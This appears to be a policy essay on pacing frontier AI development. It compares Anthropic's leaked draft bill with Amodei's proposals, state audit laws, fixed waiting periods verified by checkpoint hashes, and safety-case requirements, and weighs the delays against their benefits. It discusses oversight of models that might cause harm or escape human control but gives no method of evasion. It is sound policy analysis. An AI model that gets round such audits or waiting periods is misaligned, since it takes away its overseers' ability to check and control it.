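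Anthropic's own record is also less consistent than its essays. In June it called for mandatory testing, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said that governments should be able to block dangerous models. But on 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). It was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to safety advocates, and it differs from Amodei's November proposals on three important points:

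| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may test models** | Evaluators without a licence | The government or licensed evaluators |
| **Blocking a model** | The government has to show a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent | Testing comes with the power to block releases and internal training |
| **State laws** | Federal law overrides some of them | States can go further in most areas |

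Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. It may have changed its mind about the rest, or it may have thought in October that Congress would pass nothing stronger. The Democrats' victory in the November elections made a strict law more likely. The draft is probably the better guide to what Anthropic would settle for, because it wasn't written to impress the public.

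The audits that states now require are modest. Under the Illinois law, auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer with a weak framework can pass. The audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

California is moving more slowly toward third-party audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two new laws there. One sets up groups to write standards for auditors, and the other allows only auditors on a state register to sell AI audits. Neither law stops auditors from wanting to please their clients, but the state could punish an auditor who cheats by removing them from the register.

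### Making everyone wait

A fixed waiting period would impose a similar delay on every frontier developer. A detailed version comes from annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. It would work like this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. It sends an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights.
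2. For the next X days, staff can use that checkpoint only for safety testing, though they can keep training it.
3. After X days, they can use it for other work.

Changing the weights changes the fingerprint, which stops a developer from testing one model and then using another. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, since some faults take longer to find, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or during very long tasks. The rule would apply to models substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, and would exempt weak models. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to fight a model that was already causing damage.

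The wait doesn't block further training. If it did, developers would have a reason to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

This rule is easy to verify. The auditor only has to establish whether anyone used the model too early, mostly by checking fingerprints, dates and records of use, and doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. Anthropic's 14-day rule would be harder to check, because it allows safety and security work but bans research on capabilities, and the two overlap.

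However, ten days includes at most eight working days, well below the 20 in the European code of practice. X would have to be about 28 to allow for 20 working days.

Each waiting period also delays AI progress by much less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they lose about 12 days' work at the old speed during a 60-day wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new model delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

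Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that the 14-day wait would add up to an 84-day delay, assuming six more generations of models and no progress during each wait. That assumption is deliberately generous, so his figure is compatible with the 37-day estimate. The 37-day estimate depends on one organisation's forecasting model, but the reason for it is simple enough that other forecasting models would probably also give a short delay.

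A waiting period also doesn't require the developer to fix anything. If the tests found a serious fault on day 9, this rule alone would still let staff start using the model on day 11.

### Making everyone prove it

The other approach is to make the developer justify each model with a safety case. As Westover (2026) describes it in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, the developer has to argue convincingly before deployment that the model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the developer has to halt development until it has answered their concerns.

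Here the length of the delay depends on the model, and could range from a few days for a developer with good evidence to a year for one with bad evidence. Unlike a fixed wait, this gives developers a reason to make models that are easier to verify.

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, makes four main objections.

The first is that blocking deployment may come too late. Even a perfect test of whether a model would directly cause harm wouldn't stop someone from stealing the model, or the methods behind it, before the company deployed it. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. A company that slows down now also gives its rivals better evidence of good faith than one that promises to stop later.

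He also argues that nobody knows how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them for approval, so they would end up approving dangerous models.

The other two objections matter less to his argument. Without clear standards, auditors might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Overly strict auditors might also delay development so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

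He would rather limit AI research directly while scientists learn how to assess risk. One option is a six-month lag before a model can help with AI research. Another is to cap the computing power companies use for that research, perhaps at 10% of its level at the end of 2026, or at zero.

The best reply to the timing objection is to require a safety case earlier. Amodei's proposal, as Parekh summarises it, would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and would let testers block either. A safety case could also cover security, so a company with weak defences against theft would fail.

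The objection about judgement is harder to answer. If nobody can make a convincing case, an honest auditor should refuse every dangerous model, which would make the rule very strict. Westover's prediction of a rubber stamp therefore depends on auditors giving in to pressure. Good rules can reduce that pressure, as the new rules in Gujarat did, but only where someone else could measure the right answer.

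METR's reviews suggest what would happen without such a measure. METR twice found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but still agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic might have failed under a law that required the company to prove its case, but it would have passed under one that required the auditor to believe the model was safe. Lawmakers have to choose between these standards, and the choice could matter more than who the auditor is.

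A law could also combine the two approaches by requiring a fixed minimum wait for every model and a longer one for any model without a convincing safety case. The minimum would still provide some delay if auditors were too lenient.

### The case against mandatory checks

Critics argue that mandatory checks would protect the companies that are already ahead. A compliance cost of $1 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 2% for one with $50 million. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would draw accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

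Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a company that can afford to train a frontier model can afford a $1 million audit. A long wait for a verdict would be more serious for a new competitor, which may run out of money before it has anything to sell.

The two developers that backed audits in Illinois were among the strongest, which is consistent with critics' claim that they wanted to burden their rivals. The rest of the industry opposed audits, but may have done so simply because audits are a nuisance, so the political split doesn't show whether the critics are right about the motive.

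Matthew Petti argues in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the fear of superintelligence is leading regulators and AI executives to keep the technology in the hands of "an unaccountable monopoly". The public would then understand less about AI and have fewer tools to defend itself against harmful uses. This is a strong objection to banning independent research or models that anyone can download, but a weak one to audits, which can make public what companies would otherwise keep to themselves.

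Some supporters of strict rules share part of this worry. *Beware delaying public deployment* advises companies not to delay a model's public release unless they also delay development and their own use of the model. Anthropic's current policy is lopsided by that standard, because its staff can use a new model for any research after 14 days, while the public has to wait until Anthropic has better safeguards against misuse.

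The most serious harm from delay may be the benefits people lose. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by 126 days would result in about 2 million more deaths.

That is an enormous number, but only about 0.025% of the world's population. If going ahead without the delay risks killing everyone, the delay saves more lives than it loses as long as it lowers that risk by more than 0.025 percentage points. Petti reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next decade at 10%. The delay would only have to reduce that to 9.97%. Someone who thinks the whole risk is below 0.025% should reject the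 delay, however well companies use the time.

The delay might also increase the risk if a less careful country caught up. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a 126-day delay would use up about a third to two-thirds of it. Westover thinks the lead would shrink less than that, because much of China's progress comes from following American companies and would slow if they slowed.
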